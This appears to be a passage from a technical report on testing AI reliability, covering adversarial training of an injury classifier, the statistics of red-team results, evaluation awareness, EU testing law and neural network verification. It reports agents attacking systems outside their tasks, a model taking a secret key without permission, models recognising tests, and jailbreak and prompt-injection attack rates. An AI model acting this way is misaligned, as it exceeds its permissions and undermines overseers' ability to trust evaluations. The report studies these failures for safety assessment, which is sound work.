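These counts don't directly give the failure rate of the whole system, because some prompts need many more attempts than others. For example, the filter might accept 10 of 100 sentences proposed for a prompt about a battle, and one of those 10 might contain an injury. For a prompt about a picnic, it might accept all 100 proposed sentences, all of them harmless. Pooling the accepted sentences gives one failure in 110, or 0.9%. But the system delivers one sentence per prompt, so it would fail 10% of the time on the battle prompt and never on the picnic prompt, which averages 5%.

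Ziegler and colleagues correct for this by weighting each accepted sentence by 1/a, where a is the share of proposals that the filter accepts for that prompt. In the example, each battle sentence counts ten times, and the failure rate becomes 10/(100 + 100) = 5%. For the baseline system, the corrected estimate was 0.003%.

A tester sampling at random would therefore have to label about 30,000 outputs to expect one failure, which the team estimated would cost about $10,000, or 33 cents an output. Contractors using the rewriting tool found a failure every 13 minutes, at about $8 each, less than a thousandth of the cost of random sampling.

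When the team published these figures online, a reader objected that the comparison was unfair because contractors without the tool would also find failures much faster than random sampling would. The team agreed, tested contractors without the tool, and reported that the tool made contractors about twice as fast. The paper's averages show slightly smaller speedups. Contractors took 20 minutes without the tool and 13 with it against the baseline classifier (1.5 times as fast), and 44 and 26 minutes against the final one (1.7 times).

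At the same hourly rate, 20 minutes of unaided work costs about $12, still about 800 times cheaper than sampling. So nearly all of the saving came from having people deliberately look for failures, and the tool added a modest amount. The team suspected that the tool helped much more with blatant failures but had not measured this.

A failure found by random sampling is one that the system would produce in ordinary use, so it counts towards an estimate of how often the system fails. Ordinary use here means writing a particular kind of story, because the team had mistakenly trained the story-writer only on the first part of an alphabetical archive, which contained many stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider. A failure found by a contractor, however, may be a sentence that the story-writer would never have written. The team allowed such sentences partly to make the contractors' work easier,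 and partly because a future AI system might itself try to get something past its filter.

### What retraining changed

The table compares the baseline classifier with the one that had trained on all three kinds of attack. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Baseline | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per failure found, with the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Minutes per failure found, without it | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
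| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated failure rate of the whole system | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The attack times are the more reliable result. Contractors attacked a different classifier each day without knowing which one it was, and other people checked that their snippets described injuries. The time needed for a successful attack doubled, and the filter did not reject more harmless text.

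The drop in the failure rate, by contrast, could easily be chance. If the two estimates were exactly right, showing the difference reliably would take roughly six million labelled outputs from each system, at about $2 million per system. Some of the misses are also debatable. Four snippets got past at least one of the classifiers the team compared, and the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious. The retrained classifier caught that one but missed a remark that somebody "didn't look so good" the last time, which might have meant that he was drunk.

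Attack time can double while the failure rate barely changes. Suppose a classifier always misses deaths described in flowery language, and the system produces such a sentence once in ten million outputs. Retraining that fixes this weakness lowers the failure rate from 0.00300% to 0.00299%, a change too small to detect by sampling. But a contractor who relied on such descriptions now has to find another trick, which may take twice as long. Conversely, more training on ordinary stories might halve the failure rate by fixing the most common mistakes, but leave the missed flowery descriptions as easy to find as before.

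Ziegler told Filan that the two measures loosely match two ways an AI system with hidden aims could get through training. It could behave well until it met a situation that only arises after release, and attacks are a way to look for such situations in advance. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that testers would probably never see it, in which case the failure rate is the measure that matters.

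Another weakness of attack time is that it depends on the attackers. The contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly wrote borderline cases. They also reused a handful of strategies. One of the researchers used other strategies and needed about an hour to produce a sentence in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly, followed by a passage about camouflaged ships. The 26 minutes are therefore the time these contractors needed to find a failure that was usually borderline. Even taken at face value, the doubling raises an attacker's cost from $8 to $16, which would deter hardly anyone.

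### The team's second thoughts

A few months after the paper, Ziegler published a much more sober account, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, under his username, dmz (2022). The team had hoped for a system in which nobody could find a failure, but they fell well short. Retraining neither reduced the failure rate on random samples nor removed the worst failures. With the tool, a colleague needed about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a score of 0.10%, low enough to pass. Ziegler also regretted the tone of the team's first announcement, which had made the results sound better than they were.

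A follow-up check suggests one reason is that the network was small and had learned little from about 6,000 adversarial examples. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier would have passed more than 99% of the tool-written snippets the team had held back for validation, although most contained injuries. Any gains showed only near the bottom of the scale, where the real threshold lay.

Ziegler also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the contractors' attacks without getting better at detecting injuries in general. The paper's evidence is ambiguous. The final classifier caught most of the snippets written against earlier versions, while snippets written against it fooled the earlier versions nearly as often. This suggests that retraining had removed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. But the same contractors wrote all of these snippets with the same tool, so a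 classifier that only recognised their style would have produced similar results. Unaided attacks, which lack the tool's odd word choices, also took twice as long after retraining. This suggests that the classifier had learned more than those word choices, though it had trained on unaided attacks as well.

The post proposes three changes. The team should reward contractors for blatant failures instead of low scores. It should retrain after every small batch, so that a trick stops working soon after somebody discovers it. It should also choose a task in which failure takes skill, because a small network can miss an injury simply by not understanding the sentence, and such failures are weak evidence about more capable systems. Since the team had not done these things, Ziegler did not regard the disappointing result as proof that adversarial training can't deliver high reliability. That seems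 fair, but even in a much better version of the project, retraining on the failures found so far could show only that the classifier now handled those failures. Somebody would have to attack it again to learn about any others.

### Adversarial training since 2022

Ziegler and colleagues expected larger networks to do better. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested this on several classification tasks, such as recognising spam. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to improve, but more computation. In every model studied, the attacker gained an advantage when attacker and defender both doubled their computing power. That advantage narrowed, however, and the trend might eventually favour the defender if models and adversarial training both keep growing.

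Adversarial training has made chatbots harder to jailbreak, but it can also teach them something shallower than their developers intended. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that opens every answer to a harmful request with a refusal will look perfectly safe in an ordinary evaluation. It instead tests a model by writing the first few words of a compliant answer and seeing how the model continues. A model that has learned only to open with a refusal may carry on with the harmful answer. Ziegler had a similar worry about telltale signs, since in both cases the network may have learned the form of the training examples and not the requirement behind them.

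Developers still use filters and still judge them by the effort attackers spend. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) looking for a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to ten such questions. The estimate relies partly on hours that the red-teamers reported themselves, so it may be too high. It isn't comparable to Redwood's 26 minutes, because it is the attackers' total time rather than the time per failure, and because one borderline sentence was enough to beat Redwood's filter. In tests of the successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), red-teamers reported the development time of each attempt, which is closer to Redwood's measure.

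*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) still names lowering attack success rates as the main challenge in making models robust, and lists larger-scale adversarial training among the measures that might help. It also reports that red-teaming regularly misses failures before a model's release, and developers can't retrain a model on failures that nobody has found.

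## What a red-team test of a language model shows when it finds nothing

Redwood's contractors found failures in the injury classifier both before and after retraining, but red-teamers who test a chatbot often report that they sent several hundred harmful requests and the model refused them all. Developers publish such results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A test that finds no failures can be very strong evidence of safety or almost worthless, and a reader can work out much of the difference with simple arithmetic.

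### Zero failures in 520 prompts

Two of the best-known lists of harmful requests are AdvBench, which dates from 2023 and has 520 prompts, and HarmBench, which has 400. Suppose a model refuses everything in AdvBench. Its failure rate p may still be above zero. If the prompts are independent, a model with failure rate p gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that fits reasonably well with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

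(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983 for studies in which nothing went wrong. For 520 prompts, the rule gives 3/520, or 0.58%. The exact calculation gives 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts.

A model with a failure rate above 0.57% would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result. This does not make it 95% likely that the rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what one believed about the model before the test. In a popular product, even a 0.57% failure rate would produce many failures, about 5,700 for every million such requests.

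The limit falls only in proportion to the number of prompts. A clean result on 2,100 prompts brings it down to 0.14%.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The paper is a preprint from the research lab of APIsec, a security firm, but its argument rests on arithmetic anyone can check.

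Imagine two possible models. The unsafe one fails at some rate p, and the safer one fails half as often. (Kaur chose a half because developers most commonly claim to have cut failures by 50%.) The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result from the safer model divided by its probability from the unsafe one. Somebody who thought the two equally likely before the test should afterwards give odds equal to this ratio. For 520 prompts:

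| Failure rate of the unsafe model | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures expected from the unsafe model | 5.2 | 0.52 | 0.052 |
| Chance that the unsafe model passes cleanly | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| Chance that the safer model passes cleanly | 7.4% | 77.1% | 97.4% |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of the safer model | 13.7 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| Prompts needed for a ratio of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

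If we start out 50% confident that the tested model is the safer one, a clean result should raise our confidence to about 93% in the first column, 56% in the second, and less than 51% in the third. When failures are rare, both models usually pass, so a pass hardly helps us tell which one we tested.

The choice of a half matters most where failures are common. If the alternative is a model that never fails, the ratios become 186, 1.68 and 1.05. The first is far larger than before, but the other two are still weak evidence.

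The ratio a regulator should require depends on the stakes. If she starts with even odds that the model is safe and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, she should require a ratio of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts if the unsafe model fails on one prompt in 100, 9,204 if it fails on one in 1,000, and 92,097 if it fails on one in 10,000. For much rarer failures, reaching that ratio would take more prompts than anyone is likely to run, so the evidence has to come from other methods.

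Kaur also claims that where failures are common, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, it is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic is right, but the claim is easy to misread because both results favour the safer model. In 520 prompts, the unsafe model should fail about five times and the safer one two or three times. A single failure is fewer than expected from either model, so it favours the safer one by 6.8 to 1, compared with 13.7 to 1 for a clean result. Kaur mentions that a single failure can count in a model's favour, but a reader of the abstract would probably assume that it counts against the model.

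Rare failures are much easier to demonstrate than to rule out. At 1 in 1,000, one failure favours the unsafe description by 1.54 to 1, while a clean result favours the safer one by only 1.30 to 1. At 1 in 10,000, the ratios are 1.95 to 1 and 1.03 to 1.

### Eight test suites, judged by size

Kaur applied the same reasoning to eight collections of test prompts, four of which are in the table. The last column gives the chance of detecting a real improvement when one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%. The chances for HarmBench in the middle columns follow from the same formula.

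| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean result at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | Chance of detecting a halved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 59.3% |

If a model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, a tester needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If the model fails on 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 prompts, and none of the suites has that many.

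Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. If a developer reports that a new model did better than the old one on AdvBench, the difference may therefore be due to chance. If the older model fails on 8% of prompts, half of the suites are large enough to detect a drop to 4%.

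Kaur calls this an audit, but ran no model on any of the suites. The calculation distinguishes the suites only by size, and its failure rates are assumptions. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers in the ordinary way. XSTest measures how often a model refuses its 250 harmless prompts, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur points out both facts and says that the figures don't rank the suites by quality. The figures do show that hardly any of the suites can provide much evidence about failures rarer than one in several hundred.

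The failure rate also depends on who judges the answers. A strict judge who counts borderline answers as failures will record more failures from the same model. This makes the test more informative, because a test of a given size provides more information about common events than about rare ones. The tester must then state that her conclusion covers borderline answers too.

### Attackers who adapt

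AdvBench sends the same prompts to every model, whereas human red-teamers and automated attackers change their approach in response to the model's answers. A campaign of a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, is therefore one trial. A second trial begins only when somebody else starts from scratch without knowing what the first attacker learned. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each message as a separate trial.

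Two probabilities determine what a campaign is worth. One is the chance q₁ that it finds a failure in an unsafe model. The other is the chance q₀ that it reports a failure in a model whose risk is acceptable. This second chance is rarely zero, because a persistent attacker can draw a mild violation from a fairly safe model, and judges sometimes mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If a campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of the acceptable model is

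(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)

Kaur illustrates this with invented rates:

| Success on an unsafe model | Success on an acceptable model | Ratio after one clean campaign | Ratio after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 59,049 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

A clean campaign of the first kind is worth about as much as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list when the unsafe model fails once in 1,000. A clean campaign of the last kind is worth nothing, because it was just as likely to come up empty against either model. Yet all three have the same attack success rate of 90% on unsafe models. A red team that publishes only this number has given readers no way to tell its clean results apart from worthless ones. (One caption in the preprint puts the evidence from two of these procedures two orders of magnitude apart. The figures it describes are 3.17 and 2.92 on Kaur's logarithmic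 scale, so this must be a slip.)

In Redwood's project, for example, retraining doubled the time that contractors needed to beat the classifier. The team detected this improvement because it measured time. A day-long campaign recorded only as a success or a failure would almost certainly have succeeded both before and after retraining.

To estimate q₁, a tester needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the fault. She runs the same procedure on it and counts how often she finds the fault. Finding nothing in another model is reassuring only if the procedure has been shown to find the fault when it is there. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

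The success rate on an acceptable model is harder to measure, because the tester needs a model that everyone already accepts as safe enough. If she has none, she can assume a cautious upper limit. If campaigns succeed 90% of the time on the unsafe model and she assumes they succeed at most 50% of the time on the acceptable one, a campaign that finds nothing is at least five times as likely with the acceptable model as with the unsafe one.

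OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains something close to a positive control. Earlier that year, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face while they were supposed to be solving difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest of these exercises and planted the answer in two services outside the assignment, where an agent could get it by breaking in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on these services in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

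The older model failed often, so the test can catch this fault. If the runs were independent, a model with Sol's failure rate would complete even ten without a failure only about once in 3,200 attempts. Astra's clean result is therefore good evidence that it doesn't behave like Sol in this test.

A test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence about similar situations than about the ones it covered. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI's own test looked for the same kind of misbehaviour, an attack on systems that are not part of the task,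 and found none. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

### Ten versions of one prompt

The calculations for fixed lists treat 520 prompts as 520 separate draws. Test writers often produce prompts in families, by rewording one request or filling in a template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect,

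1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. If the results in a family are unrelated, ρ is 0. If they are always the same, ρ is 1, and each family counts as a single prompt.

Even a weak correlation makes a difference, as in Kaur's example of ρ = 0.1. With families of 10, the design effect is 1.9, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. With families of 25, the design effect is 3.4 and the equivalent number is 153, so the upper bound on the failure rate from the rule of three is about 2% instead of 0.57%. Putting the reduced number of prompts into the formula is only a rough method, as Kaur says, and a careful tester would model the correlation directly. But any positive correlation makes a clean result more likely by chance, so it weakens the evidence.

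The same problem comes up when a tester samples several responses to each prompt. Kaur describes a 2023 report on Claude 2, for which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in total. Anthropic found at least one harmful response to four of the prompts, or 1.2%. But users receive individual responses, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful ones. It could be anywhere from 4 to 20, so the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

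### Test prompts and real requests

Like the failure rates on the two-unit network, the limit from the rule of three holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If a model fails in one language and no test prompt is in that language, the test cannot detect the failure.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On measures of both shared vocabulary and similar meaning, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes, but it shows that the two lists can't represent everyday use. They might still resemble the requests of people who mean harm, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

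A change of wording can alter a model's answer, as it did in the tests built from templates, so Kaur also wants testers to report how consistent a model is across wordings and how well it withstands new kinds of attack.

One answer to the mismatch is to test on real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given its coding agent, Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had each model continue from there. Another language model simulated the tools' responses, so no real systems were affected. An automatic monitor then checked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 tasks for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%).

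A much smaller test could easily have missed these actions. A random sample of 520 of the tasks would have contained no serious flags 72% of the time for Astra and about half the time for Sol. The large sample also shows what the failures are like. For example, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service without asking permission, in order to read messages.

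The simulation is also limited because OpenAI's employees use Codex differently from customers, and OpenAI treats the results mainly as a sign of risk within the company. The simulated runs also differ detectably from real ones. When another model saw a real and a simulated run of Astra side by side and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

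### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave better than usual if it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models by asking each to classify 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

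These scores are probably an upper limit for ordinary tests, because a model may not consider the question until asked. They also partly reflect who wrote the transcript, since every model that judged the transcripts found those by Claude models more like real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues took their real conversations from public sources, which are unlikely to match any company's traffic.

Other measurements count how often a model's written reasoning mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, spent three days testing Astra for deception and sabotage. OpenAI reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness of being evaluated and so little time for testing,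 low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 showed significant evaluation awareness, which it did not always put into words. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 put such awareness into words more than earlier models did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

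Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. In the simulation with employees' tasks, Astra showed signs of recognising the test in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. Astra's stated awareness therefore does not explain its better result, though unstated awareness still might.

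Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In UK AISI's hacking exercises, Astra frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes that they are fake, the 12% overstates the danger. UK AISI doesn't know whether this is so, and notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they acted.

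Using more prompts can't solve the problem of test recognition. Suppose an unsafe model has an even chance of recognising a test, and behaves perfectly from then on if it does. It will get a clean result at least half the time, however long the test is. Even if a safe model always passes, a clean result can be at most twice as likely from the safe model as from the unsafe one. Kaur makes the general point that if a model adopts a single strategy for the whole test, the prompts can reveal no more about its safety than that strategy does. A positive control doesn't help either if it is worse at recognising tests than the model under examination, because the procedure will then find unsafe behaviour more often in the control than in an equally unsafe model that recognises the test.

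### What red-teaming does well

The main purpose of red-teaming is to find failures, and a clean result is a by-product. Each of the limits above matters much less once a tester has found a failure. A prompt that repeatedly draws a harmful answer shows that the model can give it, and the only remaining doubt is whether the result is a false alarm. If harmless behaviour would be mistaken for a confirmed failure once in 100 cases, Kaur's formula gives a ratio of 100 to 1 in favour of the model being capable of the harmful answer.

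Developers can repair what red-teamers find. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker and then checks that they resist attacks from earlier rounds. OpenAI also takes half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it kept out of training, to check whether a model has learned to resist attacks other than those it was trained on. Redwood's team had no such check when it suspected that its classifier had only learned to recognise the contractors' attacks.

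Language models have clearly become more resistant to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads. On OpenAI's own tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. On 1,810 attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The first pair of figures understates the risk because a real attacker can try more than once.

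In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company representatives from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They called red-teaming a pillar of risk assessment and listed it among the methods for verifying that a system works as specified. They also said that red teams sometimes fail to find weaknesses, that current tests can't rule out a given harmful behaviour, and that the worst behaviour a test uncovers is only a lower limit on the worst a model could do. Their evidence included a competition in which people found over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems.

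Some weaknesses of red-teaming come from who does it. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, say its main aim is to cover everything that could go wrong. They cite critics who doubt that a developer's own staff can achieve this, because the staff tend to be too alike and to rely on the company's own list of harms. They also describe three exercises open to outsiders. In the first, run with the US standards institute NIST in autumn 2024, any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong and a film guide reveal endings. A later exercise in Singapore looked for bias in nine countries and languages.

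These exercises have a statistical advantage that Kennedy and colleagues don't discuss. Attempts by several hundred strangers who each start from scratch are much closer to independent trials than several hundred attempts by one team. The advantage shrinks if participants share tricks, as competitors may. Volunteers without special training may also have little chance of finding a failure that takes expertise, so a public exercise needs a positive control as much as any other.

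### The duty to test in European law

Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has required adversarial testing by providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU market. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. *Recital 114*, which gives the reasoning behind the duty, adds that evaluation should take place in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that the testers may be the provider's own staff or independent outsiders.

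Article 55 does not specify a number of trials or require a positive control. Its second paragraph, as reproduced on the website of the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, leaves such details to codes of practice and European standards. Until a standard is published, a provider can show that it complies by following a code of practice. A provider that follows neither must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

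The duty to document could be as valuable as the duty to test. Kaur reviewed nine public reports by leading developers and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the reports included how strongly the trials were correlated. Without the number of trials, a reader can't even apply the rule of three.

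## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks checked by bound propagation

A network can pass red-team testing and still have failures that nobody triggered. If a network is small and has few inputs, a calculation can rule out such failures for every input in a stated range. Researchers have done this most often with a set of networks that tell a drone how to avoid another aircraft.

### From a table to 45 networks

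ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of scores, but the table is too large for the computers on today's aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a neural network that approximates the table and performed as well as it in simulations. To match the speed of a table lookup, the developers divided the table into parts and trained a small network on each.

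In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its 45 networks took up less than 3 MB and replaced a 2 GB table. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases). It takes five numbers that describe how the drone and the other aircraft are moving, and returns five scores. One score is for "clear of conflict", which lets the drone keep its course, and the other four are for different turns. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

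A network that approximates a table can differ from it anywhere, including at points where the difference is dangerous. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) avoids this problem by storing the table as a graph of yes-or-no questions, with repeated parts stored only once. The graph takes less memory than the table but gives exactly the same advice. If it fits in a drone's memory, there is much less reason to use a network. The 45 networks would still be useful for testing verifiers, which is their main role in research.

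### One requirement written out

Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Let y₁ be the score for "clear of conflict" and y₂ to y₅ the scores for the four turns. The precondition gives each of the five inputs a range, which together describe a nearby intruder heading for the drone. The postcondition is

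y₁ > min(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅)

so at least one turn always scores lower than "clear of conflict". A witness against the requirement would be a point within the ranges where y₁ is no greater than any of the other four scores.

Bound propagation can prove the requirement by showing that y₁ − y₂ is positive throughout the ranges. But one turn may have the lower score when the intruder is slightly to the left, and a different turn when it is slightly to the right. The requirement is then true even though no single difference is positive everywhere, so the verifier has to divide the problem into cases.

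### How Reluplex searches

A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units, a number with 91 digits. For each combination, the network is a linear formula that standard methods can check, but there are far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm avoids most of this work by postponing the choice between on and off.

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard way of finding values that satisfy a list of linear equations and limits. It treats each ReLU as two variables, the sum going in and the value coming out, and temporarily allows them to break the ReLU relation. For example, suppose we search the two-unit network from the start of this report for a point where y is at least 1.6, which would violate requirement B. Let z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1 be the sums going into the two units.

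1. Start with every variable at 0. The equations hold, but y is too small.
2. Raise h1 to 1.6, which makes y = 1.6. Now h1 disagrees with its ReLU, because z1 is still 0.
3. Raise z1 to 1.6, for instance with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = −0.8. This makes z2 = −1.6, so h2 should be 0, and it is.

All the constraints now hold, so (0.8, −0.8) is a witness, and the search found it without splitting into cases. On harder problems, repairing one ReLU may upset another. Reluplex then sometimes has to assume that a unit is on, and go back and try "off" if that leads to a contradiction. If every assumption leads to a contradiction, no witness exists and the requirement is proven. Katz and colleagues found that many of the ReLUs never had to be dealt with during a search, which cut the number of possibilities by a factor of at least ten.

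They also proved that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and that for certain inputs, small changes don't alter the advice. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original verification run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

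### Branch and bound

Most of today's leading verifiers combine fast bounds with the same split into on and off, a method called branch and bound. On the two-unit network, plain interval arithmetic could not prove requirement A because its upper bound was 4 and the limit is 3. Branch and bound can prove it by splitting on the first unit. If that unit is on, x1 − x2 is at least 0, so x2 − x1 is at most 0 and the second unit must be off. Then h1 is at most 2, h2 is 0, and y is at most 2. If the first unit is off, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 2, so y is again at most 2. Both cases stay below 3, which proves A.

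Requirement B has a limit of 1.5, so the bound of 2 is too high in both cases. The verifier then runs the network at the point where the bound reaches its maximum. In the first case this point is (1, −1), where the network's actual output y is 2, so the point is a witness. If the network had given a value within the limit there, the verifier would have treated the result as a false alarm and split again.

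In a deeper network, fixing one unit tightens the bounds in all later layers. This often shows that other units can only be on, or only off, so the verifier doesn't need to split on them. It can therefore sometimes finish after a few hundred cases, even though the number of combinations is enormous.

The order in which a verifier checks cases also matters. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small network's output must stay above −2.5. The verifier computes a safety margin for each case, and a positive margin proves that the requirement holds there. The margin for the whole problem is −2.7, but the suspected counterexample is a false alarm. Splitting the problem gives two cases with margins of −2.52 and −2.65, and their suspected counterexamples are also false alarms. Splitting both of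 these gives four cases. Two have positive margins, one has a margin of −0.75 and remains open, and one has a margin of −2 and contains a real counterexample.

An ordinary verifier examines all seven cases in turn. After the first split, Fukuda and colleagues' method continues with the case with the worse margin, and it finds the witness after five cases. On 552 problems with image classifiers, it was up to 24.7 times as fast as existing verifiers. It is faster because it finds witnesses sooner, so the order helps much less if the requirement is true and the verifier has to close every case anyway.

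### Why attacks come first

A verifier that relies on bounds alone could spend hours splitting cases before it finds a counterexample to a false requirement. Many verifiers therefore start with an attack, such as the projected gradient descent used on image classifiers. A successful attack produces a counterexample in seconds. If the attack fails, the verifier has lost little time and goes on to compute bounds. The user gets a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

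Comparing SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, with full verifiers shows how much each stage contributes. Its author deliberately left out branch and bound, so it runs a gradient attack, tries to prove the requirement with linear bounds, and then stops. The competition includes 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, covering four requirements on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. SuperSimple proved 54 and found witnesses for 38. Three full verifiers, with less than two minutes for each question, answered all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 witnesses.

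Branch and bound, combined with better attacks, added 85 proofs and nine counterexamples. The simple attack had found nothing on those nine questions, so a tester using it alone would not have discovered that the requirements were false.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Teams submit their tools, and the organisers run them on rented computers of equal cost. Each question, or instance, consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025, one withdrew, and the main track had 16 sets of questions. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 questions in all.

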